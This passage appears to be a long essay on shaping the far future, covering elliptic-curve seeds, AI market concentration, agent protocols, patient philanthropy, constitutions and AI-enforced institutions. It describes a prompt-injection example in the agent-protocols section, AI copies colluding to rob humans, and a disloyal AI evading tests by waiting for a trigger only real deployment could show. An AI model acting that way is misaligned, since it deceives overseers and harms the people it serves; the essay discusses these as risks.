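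In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers and its AI model Claude found the real source of the seeds, a standard random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a separate program. The seed for P-256 dates from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

This makes a hidden weakness much less likely. In 2017, two cryptographers described how an agency might try about 2⁷⁰ seeds to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Even if the NSA could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each produced, it had only about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. If finding a weak curve takes about 2⁷⁰ attempts, that gives roughly a one in a trillion chance of success. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely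 rules out the technique. The procedure generates about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, which remains a small puzzle.

In MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder's framework, the value of b was highly contingent, since starting the generator a second later would have given everyone a different number. It has also been persistent, but it had almost no significance because nearly any other seed would have worked equally well.

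Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, mattered a great deal but didn't last. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes these standards, withdrew it in 2014, the year after leaked documents pointed to the backdoor. It makes sense that people leave harmless arbitrary choices alone and remove harmful ones once they find them, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

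### What quantum computers will and won't erase

A large enough quantum computer could work out k from kG, so NIST plans to retire the curves. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the algorithms to be retired and their replacements. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will deprecate the old algorithms after 2030, meaning that anyone still using them accepts some risk, and disallow them after 2035. On that schedule, the curves will have lasted about 35 years.

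A quantum computer would break every elliptic curve, including Curve25519, a rival design by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. The NSA and anyone who campaigned in the 2000s for a better curve would then lose their influence at the same time. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event.

The replacements may not last as long. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use depended on HAWK. In November, Anthropic published a faster quantum method for solving some mathematical problems related to two of NIST's three new standards. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that an independent panel of 21 cryptographers found the method would need more computing power than known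 attacks at the key sizes in use. NIST (2026) remains confident in the new standards but wants organisations to adopt them sooner. If AI keeps finding weaknesses at this rate, any particular algorithm will be more likely to be replaced in a given year.

Some of the switch to post-quantum encryption has been quick. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, says that 73 per cent of the human traffic through its network now uses it, according to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. NIST finalised the first standards a little over two years earlier. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the equipment that browsers connect to, so they could update both ends of a connection without waiting for everyone else.

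Signatures are harder to change. An authority that issues digital passports with new signatures gains little until border officers, banks and software suppliers can all check those signatures. NIST estimates that past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to MeriTalk.

The institutions that a security system relies on can outlast its algorithms. When a browser connects to a bank, it accepts the bank's public key because a certificate authority, an organisation that the browser's makers have decided to trust, has signed a certificate for it. Replacing the elliptic curve used in the certificate leaves that authority in place. Biometric Update recommends "cryptographic agility", which means designing systems so that engineers can swap algorithms without redesigning the rest of the system. Easier swaps also remove an occasion to reconsider who should issue certificates. For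 someone who cares about decentralised security, the choice of authorities therefore probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Hardware offers a more immediate opportunity for influence. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that some parts of a device may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. One such part is the hardware root of trust, which typically checks whether the device's start-up software is genuine. Whoever holds the matching private key decides what the machine will run. Fakti reports that new commercial products for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, so suppliers have to revise these components now.

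Chip suppliers could also decide whether the manufacturer, the owner or several parties together should hold the keys to the chips. In a society of machine minds, that choice would determine who controls the minds. The chips will wear out within a few decades at most, so the choice will last only if later designers copy it.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent:

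$$\text{HHI}=\sum_i s_i^2$$

The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market with thousands of tiny firms. In cloud computing, where companies rent out computing power over the internet, Amazon had roughly 30 per cent of the world market in 2025, Microsoft 20 and Google 13. The squares of these shares add up to 900 + 400 + 169 = 1,469. If no other company had more than 5 per cent, the rest added at most about 180, so the index was between 1,470 and 1,650. Under the US merger guidelines of 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so one between Amazon and Microsoft would have added 1,200.

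AI chips are a more extreme case, because Nvidia dominates the market. Any company with 80 per cent of sales puts the index at 6,400 or more, however many rivals it has. Several competing companies make the most capable AI models, but the index is calculated as if they were independent, and they often aren't. For example, Google sells its own models and has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. The index also depends on what the shares measure, since the company with the most users may not have the most revenue or computing power.

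### Whether a limit on concentration would hold

Courts, competition agencies and governments could try to keep the AI industry fragmented, but high costs may limit how many companies can survive. Suppose a company has to spend $50 billion a year to keep its models competitive, and all the companies together earn $200 billion a year before paying that cost. At most four of them can break even. If the cost doubles while earnings stay the same, only two can. A regulator might keep eight companies going with subsidies, but most would fail or merge once the subsidies stopped.

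The American telephone industry shows how this can happen. In 1984 a legal settlement forced AT&T to give up its local telephone business, which became seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, four of the seven had merged into the company now called AT&T, and two others into Verizon. If the seven had been equal in size and the only companies in the market, the index would have risen from 1,429 to 4,286. Those figures exaggerate the change for customers, because the regional companies mostly served different places and each household usually had only one local supplier anyway. Still, the structure that the settlement imposed had largely disappeared after 22 years.

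The US communications regulator's Carterfone ruling of 1968 was less dramatic than the break-up of AT&T but probably had a more lasting effect. It allowed customers to attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's network. Manufacturers went on to sell answering machines and modems, and many households first reached the internet through a modem and a telephone line. The right to connect survived the break-up and the mergers. It worked like a technical standard, because each new device gave more people a reason to keep it.

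Competition cases usually lead to temporary remedies. In September 2025 a US judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. The order was to last six years.

Even six years might be enough if the industry passes a turning point in that time, like the one in Arthur's model of competing technologies. AI could have such a point if the leading company's models help it build better models faster than its rivals can. A temporary limit that kept any company from reaching that point could have permanent effects. If concentration comes from high fixed costs instead, the same limit would only delay it. There are signs of both, and regulators have no reliable way to tell how much each contributes.

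### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't withdraw it or raise the price. Open-weight models therefore give companies an alternative to a few large suppliers, though they can create a different kind of dependence.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is a security risk, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They say that removing the models later would take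 years. They want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

Removing a model may take some companies longer than others. A company that uses one to summarise customer reviews can often switch its software to another model and test the results in a few weeks. A company that has retrained a model on its own data, or built it into equipment that customers already own, has much more to redo. If the chairs are right about the switching cost, every product that includes the models will make a restriction more expensive.

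Any single model is a poor way to influence the distant future, because companies replace models within months. Its descendants might have a more lasting influence. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones or start from published weights, so some of the original's traits can pass to models its makers never saw. This resembles Hanson's strategy of having descendants, and it has the same weakness. Later developers can train those traits away, and probably will whenever they drive customers away.

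### How agents reach tools and each other

An AI agent that books travel needs access to calendars, airlines and payment systems. Without a common standard, programmers have to write a separate connection for every pair of agent and tool. Ten agents and 100 tools would need 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, programmers would write one implementation for each agent and each tool, or 110 in total.

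Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. A tool's owner runs a small program called a server. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of available actions that describes each one and says what information it requires. The agent's model picks an action, the software around the model sends the request, and the server returns the result. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within months, although it came from a competitor. After about a year there were more than 10,000 public servers.

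In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task and follow the progress without seeing how it works internally. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, that June. Anthropic placed its own protocol in a new fund there in December. No single company now owns either standard, though engineers from the large AI companies still do much of the work and have the most influence over changes.

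These protocols are newer than almost anything else in the computer-intensive parts of society, and agents aren't yet tied to decades of old software, so the protocols are a promising place to introduce capabilities. Suppose an agent has access to someone's whole mailbox and reads a message containing the hidden instruction "forward everything to this address". If the model follows the instruction, the mail system will receive a properly authorised request and carry it out. An agent permitted only to read one conversation and draft a reply couldn't do the same damage, even if it tried to follow the instruction. Developers can build either kind of agent on the present protocols. Broad permissions are more convenient, so many users will probably grant them unless the standard or the software makes narrow ones the default.

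### Identity and accountability for agents

Peterson and colleagues list six ways to get an agent, human or artificial, to do what the person giving it a task intended. That person can choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, limit what it may do, explain the task clearly, reward good work and monitor the results. The agent protocols mainly help with explaining tasks. Choosing and monitoring agents requires a way to tell them apart and to find out who is responsible for each one.

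*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of shared systems. The first would link an agent's actions to a user or company, or certify facts about how the agent behaves. The second would shape how agents deal with each other, such as by letting them make binding commitments. The third would detect and repair harm through incident reports and ways to reverse an agent's actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) suggests extending the login systems that websites already use. An agent would carry one credential that identifies its user, another that identifies the agent, and a third that records what the user has allowed it to do.

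The third credential resembles a capability, but the first two work on a different principle. Anyone who holds a pure capability can use it, whereas accountability requires knowing who made the request. A system can combine the two by letting permissions pass freely and recording each transfer, though this reduces privacy somewhat.

Identity also gives power to whoever issues it. If shops, banks and cloud companies all refuse to deal with unregistered agents, the registrar can exclude an agent from most of the economy by cancelling its registration. People could use that power to stop a dangerous machine mind, but a government or company could just as easily use it against its opponents' agents. Having several registrars would make abuse harder but give a dangerous agent more places to apply. Any plan to steer a machine society through agent identity should therefore consider carefully who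 can cancel a registration and on what grounds.

Each additional user would be a reason to keep these standards, as with the telephone rule of 1968. AI might weaken that reason for the purely technical parts, because an agent that can read a tool's manual and write its own connection needs a common format less. Writing 1,000 separate connections is also little work if machines can do it in an afternoon.

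Agreements about responsibility are harder to replace in this way. If an agent buys the wrong goods, code cannot settle whether the user, the developer or the shop must pay. The parties need a rule they all accept and evidence they all trust. That evidence will often be a digital signature, and Biometric Update notes that AI agents increasingly depend on cryptographic certificates, which quantum computers could allow attackers to forge. People designing agent identity now can avoid repeating the long replacement of the elliptic curves by making the signature algorithm easy to change from the start. The rules about who is responsible for an agent could then stay in force through many changes of algorithm.

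## Saving resources for organisations to spend later

People who design standards for AI agents have to guess what machine minds will need. Someone who saves money can leave that judgment to whoever spends it later, who will know more. The difficulty is protecting the money and keeping it with people who will spend it as the saver intended.

### Why a patient saver's share grows

If investments return r a year and the world economy grows by g a year, a fund that reinvests everything it earns multiplies its share of the world's wealth over t years by

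$$\left(\frac{1+r}{1+g}\right)^t$$

If the fund earns 5 per cent a year and the economy grows at 3 per cent, the fund grows about 131-fold in a century while the economy grows 19-fold, so the fund's share rises about 6.8 times. The formula assumes that total wealth grows in line with the economy. It works only while the fund is small, because the fund's share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The economist Philip Trammell attributes the gap between returns and growth to impatience. He says in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) that most people care less about their distant future than about the present, and less still about their descendants, so anyone willing to wait can earn a premium. For example, a 100-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90 per cent as much as buying the land. Someone could buy the land and sell a 100-year lease on it, paying in effect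 about a tenth of the price for the right to use it after the lease ends.

American shares have returned over 7 per cent a year after inflation for the past century. That probably overstates what a saver should expect, because people tend to calculate returns from stock markets that still exist, which leaves out cases like Russia, where investors lost everything after 1917. Trammell accepts this and uses lower returns in his own examples.

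### How savers lose control of their money

A fairly small yearly risk of losing everything can cancel the whole gain. If that risk is a constant 2 per cent, a fund has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century, so its expected value at the end is about 0.91 times the starting sum.

| Yearly chance of losing everything | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected multiple of the original share |
|---|---|---|
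| 0% | 100% | 6.8 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 4.1 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.04 |

Governments can seize a fund, and they have more reason to try if it is very large. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Trammell, suggests splitting a large fund into smaller ones, and Trammell adds that a large fund also has more money to protect itself. Managers can do a lot of damage without stealing, through fees and poor choices. If these lower the return from 5 to 4 per cent, a fund that never suffers a disaster multiplies its share by only 2.6 in a century.

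The money can also survive while its purpose changes, which is a form of value drift. Some medieval religious orders began with vows of poverty and owned palaces 200 years later. Reformers founded stricter branches, but the old orders kept the money. After what he calls a cursory look at institutions that were meant to last and had fairly clear values, Trammell very tentatively estimated the combined rate of value drift and expropriation at 0.5 per cent a year. He left out family trusts, which did badly. The real rate may well be higher, since institutions that failed early are easier to overlook.

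Drift can even be hard to recognise. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, is over 400 years old. If its trustees started helping other poor Londoners, they might be betraying the founder's wishes or following them, depending on whether the founder cared about Scots in particular or saw them as the neediest people at the time.

The law can also stop a fund from growing. US foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 5 per cent and spends 5 per cent doesn't grow. If the economy grows at 3 per cent a year, the foundation shrinks relative to the economy by about 95 per cent in a century.

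### Franklin's 200-year bequests

Benjamin Franklin tried this kind of saving with his own money. In 1785 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour wrote a parody in which a character called Fortunate Richard leaves a small sum to collect interest for 500 years. Franklin wrote back to thank him for a great idea, according to DeLeon (1993). When Franklin died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship.

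Franklin's forecasts, given in *The Last Page*, imply interest of about 5 per cent. After 100 years each fund would hold £131,000, and the city would spend £100,000 on public works. The rest would grow to £4,061,000 after another century, of which the city would get £1,061,000 and the state £3 million. Franklin let the city and state decide how to spend the final sum, "not presuming to carry my views further" (When and Where in Boston, *Franklin Fund is established*).

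By 1907 Philadelphia's fund held $172,350, less than a third of Franklin's forecast for 1890, partly because apprenticeships had declined. The city gave $133,076 of this to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. *The Philadelphia Bequest* (Stewart) reports that in 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman 1990) gives only $520,000 for Philadelphia. This is probably the city's own share, since Franklin's formula would have given it about $522,000 of the $2 million.

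Massachusetts passed a law in 1958 to end its trust early, but the attempt failed in court, according to Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*. The book chapter *Bicentennial* notes that the final payment arrived when the state had a two-year deficit of nearly $1 billion. Philadelphia nearly spent some of its money on an Aretha Franklin concert, Billy Penn (2023) reports. The Franklin Institute and several community foundations eventually shared the city's money.

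Both funds lasted 200 years, and much of the money went to things Franklin would probably have approved of, but neither gained influence by waiting. Boston's £1,000 was worth about $4,400 at the time, so it grew roughly 1,000-fold, or 3.5 per cent a year. The US economy grew about 30,000-fold in money terms over the same period. Even with no withdrawals after the first century, the fund's share of the economy would have fallen to about a seventh of its starting level. The United States grew unusually fast, so the comparison is harsh, but it shows that a fund can avoid every disaster and still shrink relative to the economy.

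### Trammell's model of patient philanthropy

Trammell argues that many donors should nevertheless practise patient philanthropy, investing their money for decades or centuries before giving it away. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) formally models two funders who want to fund the same public good. They earn the same return and can see each other's spending, but one discounts the future more heavily.

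In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until their money runs out, and then the patient one takes over. The patient funder waits because the other is already spending more in the early years than the patient one thinks worthwhile. If each doubling of yearly spending adds the same benefit, the changeover comes after

$$t^*=\frac{1}{\delta_H}\ln\left(1+\frac{B_H\,\delta_H}{B_L\,\delta_L}\,e^{\delta_L/\delta_H-1}\right)$$

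years, where $B_H$ and $B_L$ are the budgets of the impatient and patient funders, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_L$ are their yearly discount rates. If the rates are 2 and 0.5 per cent and the budgets are equal, the patient funder should wait 53 years. If the patient funder starts with 1 per cent of the combined money, the wait is about 262 years.

The advice to save depends on the fund staying safe, on returns exceeding the rate at which doing good gets more expensive, and on the present not being an unusually important time to spend. The fund must also be free to wait. Trammell finds that for a very small patient funder, a legal minimum on yearly spending is almost as costly as losing the whole budget.

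Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that a donor could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it. This objection is reasonable if the donor wants to help those people, but it matters less if the donor wants to steer the future, because the donor would lose control of how the money was spent.

Greaves and colleagues suggest a fund that waits for a good opportunity to shape the long-term future, such as the period before advanced AI is widely deployed. The charity Founders Pledge has started such a fund with $1 million, as it explains in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Now is probably a time to spend, by the test that Greaves and colleagues propose. Waiting also gains little if machine minds are close, because ten years of saving raises a fund's share by only 21 per cent at the returns and growth rates used above.

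### Why long-lived groups don't save more

Nations, religions and ethnic groups can outlive any individual, and they have competed for influence for thousands of years. Hanson asks in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* why these groups don't save more if saving buys influence so cheaply. Their saving should have pushed returns down towards the growth rate, but returns have long stayed well above it.

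One of his three explanations is that genes still control how much people care about the future. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so evolution should make parents value benefits to the next generation about half as much as benefits to themselves. Over a 30-year generation, that is a discount of about 2.3 per cent a year. A commenter replied that ageing alone explains most of this impatience, because people have less use for money when they are old.

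Another explanation is that humans are bad at long-term plans, and groups have learned not to trust anyone with a large store of wealth. Groups put their effort into converts, children, prestige and war instead, because dishonest or foolish officials find those harder to waste. Hanson leans towards the remaining explanation, that cultures learn slowly and haven't yet found a reliable general way to make long-term plans and hold assets for them. Franklin's bequests fit either of these explanations, since the trustees kept the money safe but lent it to a shrinking trade and earned less than he expected.

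The explanations matter because machine minds might not share the human weaknesses behind the high returns. A machine has no genes to make it impatient, and it may be better than people at carrying out a plan. If many machine minds save patiently, returns will move closer to the growth rate, and a human fund will gain less by waiting.

### What machine labour does to returns

In his 2016 essay, Hanson expects that once machines do nearly all the work, humans will have to live on assets such as shares, patents and land. He thinks asset values would grow about as fast as the economy. Anyone without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

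Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, work out how this would affect the distribution of wealth. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent, with most of the rest going to workers. When people accumulate more tools without more workers to use them, each new tool is worth less and wages rise. Trammell and Patel think this effect has kept wealth accumulation from steadily widening income inequality. If robots can do all the work, the effect disappears and capital's share rises towards 100 per cent.

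They expect interest rates many times higher than 5 per cent. In a simple model, every unit of capital produces A units of output a year, however much capital there is. If owners on average reinvest a fraction s of their income, and capital doesn't wear out, investments return A while the economy grows at sA. Suppose A is 100 per cent and s is 80 per cent. A fund that reinvests everything would then multiply its share by 6.8 in about 18 years, instead of a century. If everyone reinvested everything, the fund's share wouldn't grow, however high the return.

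Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to people who were already very rich when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. The winners among them would be those who saved most, could commit their heirs to saving, and invested roughly according to the Kelly rule. An investor following that rule chooses the level of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. On a repeated even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the investor would stake 20 per cent of their wealth each time. Someone who always stakes everything has a higher expected wealth but will almost certainly go broke.

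Ordinary savings may not keep up, because most people may own the wrong assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, and a cheap house doesn't help to make robots. Small investors also usually can't buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

Machine labour could also remove some of the old dangers to a fund. Trammell and Patel think an AI agent may be easier to commit to a fixed policy than a human trustee, which would reduce value drift. The 5 per cent spending rule would hardly matter to a foundation earning 100 per cent a year. But Trammell and Patel also recommend a steep tax on large holdings of capital, preferably worldwide, as essentially the only way to limit inequality. A fund that came to own a noticeable share of the world would be an obvious target for such a tax, which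 would push its share back down.

### Whether human owners would stay in control

According to TBPN Digest's *AI inequality and the 22nd century* (2026), the technology writer Ben Thompson asks whether inequality would matter if robots made everything people want. It might not matter much for comfort, but it does matter for steering the future, because a person can live in luxury and still own too little to affect what anyone else does.

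A more damaging criticism is that AI systems could end up owning most of the capital. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, comparing human owners with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they lost their dominance, even in countries without a revolution. Factories and railways replaced land as the most valuable kind of capital. Landowners couldn't easily invest in every new business, and they didn't know enough about factories to charge industrialists all that a site was worth. Millidge also notes that shareholders have little control over managers, and would have less over AI managers that think faster and know more.

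Even small losses matter when growth is fast. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, human owners lose a tenth of the growth on their capital to AI systems. Their wealth then grows to 1.9 times its previous size while the economy doubles, so their share falls by 5 per cent per doubling and halves after about 14 doublings. That takes about two centuries if the economy doubles every 15 years, as it did when Hanson wrote, but just over a year if it doubles every month.

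Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another replied that this average no longer includes most noble families. A more important objection was that people might build AI systems loyal to their owners, as if many of the new industrialists had worked for the aristocrats. Landowners never had that option, so their history can't settle whether the objection is right.

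### Whether machines would respect human property

All of this assumes that machine minds will keep treating human ownership as binding. Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should rely on law for this. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares the prospect of living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a foreign country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need the residents to respect their property but not to share their values. He thinks humans could live comfortably on their investments if machines "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings now and secure property rights later could ensure that many descendants survive.

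In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace suggests why powerful machines might obey a law that protects weak humans, even if the machines are not kind. Law works when a large majority commits to punishing anyone who robs a minority. A group that wants to rob humans has to recruit most of the powerful agents before any of them reports the plot, and the recruits have to worry that they will be the next minority to be robbed.

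The protection is much weaker if power is concentrated. Suppose each recruit has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot. A plot that needs three agents stays secret 97 per cent of the time, while one that needs 500 stays secret less than 1 per cent of the time. But 500 copies of the same AI model may all make the same decision. If they do, the chance that the plot is reported is closer to the chance with one recruit than with 500 independent ones.

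Machines might also need law less than people do. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, argues that rules help people cope with limited memory, bias and difficulty in coordinating, and that agents without those limits have less reason to value rules. Machines that could settle disputes among themselves without human property law might keep it only out of goodwill towards people.

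Grace worries most about an obvious dividing line between humans and machines. Machines could then expect each other to take the same side, and could rob humans without fearing that they would be next. She therefore thinks it would be terrible to give humans and machines separate legal systems from the start. Someone who plans to leave money for the machine era has a reason to want machines to use the same courts, contracts and property registers as people, even if separate ones would be faster and cheaper.

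## Large political institutions and rules enforced by AI

People who save for the machine era depend on courts and property registers that others run. The political route is to try to shape such institutions directly. Hanson thinks regulating a machine society would require detailed monitoring, strong penalties and perhaps global reach.

Better monitoring can partly make up for weaker penalties. Suppose a company can earn £10 million by breaking a rule, and inspectors catch one violation in twenty. The fine has to exceed £200 million to make violations unprofitable. If the company is worth only £100 million, it can't pay that much, so no fine will deter it unless inspectors catch more than one violation in ten.

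Hanson suggests that someone who believes most of the world shares their aims might promote a stronger world government and get it to commit to their plan, though he adds that such commitments can be hard to arrange. They would also have to last, and the best record of how long such commitments last comes from national constitutions.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. They treated a constitution as ended when a government suspended it, or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. The average constitution lasted 17 years, and half had ended within 18 years. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years. In a later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they estimated that half had ended within 19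 years.

A constant risk of 3.8 per cent a year would also end half of all constitutions by age 18, and would leave about 15 per cent at age 50. The actual share was somewhat higher (the 2007 paper gives 19 per cent in one place and 25 in another), so the risk seems to fall with age. According to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), it peaks at about age 15 and is roughly a quarter lower by age 50. This decline makes little difference over millennia, since even at 2 per cent a year, a constitution would have about two chances in a billion of lasting another thousand years. Sweden's constitution lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974.

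Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found that constitutions have lasted an average of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, and about 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. He also found that many countries in these regions now replace their constitutions less often. Spain's eleven constitutions before 1945 lasted 12 years on average, for example, and its two since then have averaged 29. Elkins and colleagues had found the opposite trend worldwide, with an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 since. Jones didn't look at Africa, Asia or Eastern Europe, where many of the newer constitutions are.

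An easily amended constitution had a 70 per cent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues explain this by the ambitions of presidents and other leaders. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. In the 1990s, several Latin American presidents faced similar limits and got their constitutions amended instead. Those constitutions survived, but a founder who mainly cared about the limit on presidential terms would still have failed to preserve it.

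The lifespan of a constitution can also understate how long its contents last. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. For a constitution before and after a year of amendments, the correlation was 0.98. So drafters of a new constitution still keep much of the old one. This fits Hanson's view that general practices outlast the systems that contain them.

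A constitution also needs people who will enforce it. Anyone who resists a president alone will probably lose, so most people will give in unless they expect others to resist too. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written constitution helps by making clear to everyone what counts as a violation. Mexico's 1917 constitution was so widely respected that its one-term limit for presidents has held. But each generation of citizens, judges and soldiers has to choose again whether to defend the rules.

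### Binding AI rules in late 2026

Few binding rules deal specifically with advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI there. Under the Act, a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is helping the European Commission assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is close to the detailed monitoring Hanson had in mind.

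International rules are at an earlier stage. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to start drafting rules and left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. States have also pledged not to let AI control decisions about nuclear weapons. As *Here Are The Pathways* points out, nobody can check whether they keep this pledge, because they would have to reveal information about their nuclear systems that they keep secret.

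Other proposals go much further. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher admits that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month once AI passes an agreed threshold, and use that month to hold a global convention. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he tentatively prefers a project that several governments would oversee to one run by the US government, private companies or the UN.

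So few rules are in force that people can still shape the first ones. That influence won't last long if the rules are as fragile as most constitutions, but AI might make the rules last longer.

### Storing goals without error

Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that, given AGI, people could build AI-enforced institutions to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In these institutions, AI systems built to keep to the rules would interpret and enforce them.

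Governments have fallen in the past for several reasons. Other countries invade them, which is how Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technologies favour people with different values, and soldiers join rebellions. AI could weaken each of these causes, though some may matter less than people think. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

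The first step is to preserve the institution's goals. A written constitution doesn't cover cases its drafters never considered. With AGI, the founders could train an AI system for years on how they would apply their rules in unusual cases, and then store it. Future officials could ask the system about new cases instead of arguing over what the text means. If brain emulation becomes possible, founders could also store copies of their own minds.

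Computers can protect such a store from random faults by keeping several copies of each number and using the value that most copies share. Long calculations need the same protection, because an early fault could corrupt every later step. The usual method is to perform each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the repetitions. Keeping copies in many places also protects against fires and earthquakes. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid.

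A perfectly stored goal is no use unless the AI systems pursue it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system the goals its builders intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution would have to solve only a relatively simple version of it. The AI systems wouldn't have to be more capable than humans. They could also be slow and expensive to check, provided the institution could stop anyone from using faster, unchecked systems. And founders who would otherwise hand over to generations of successors might prefer an AI system that only mostly shared their goals.

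### Consulting reset copies

AI systems that work in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because the hardware is working correctly. For example, a system that enforces a ban on a weapon might read an argument for allowing the weapon and be persuaded.

Finnveden and colleagues rely most on going back to an earlier copy of the system, one that hasn't had centuries to drift. When an important question comes up, the institution starts the original system from storage, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a judgment. Suppose the founders wanted free elections, and 300 years later somebody proposes giving a vote to each of a million copies of one machine mind. The original would need a briefing on this unfamiliar idea, and whoever writes the briefing could influence the answer. So the institution would give several copies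 the evidence in different orders, let them discuss it, and ask some of them how to brief the others. It would treat an answer that depends on the order as a warning sign.

Other systems can't start afresh every day, because their work takes months or years. For AI engineers, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having supervisors approve each new design. The supervisors would be copies of the same system that spend much less time on the subject. The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies, without telling them which emergencies were real. A disloyal system could evade these tests by waiting to act until it saw a signal the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Supervisors would need to inspect the system's internal calculations to catch this. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution willing to commit the resources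 could more likely than not make this work.

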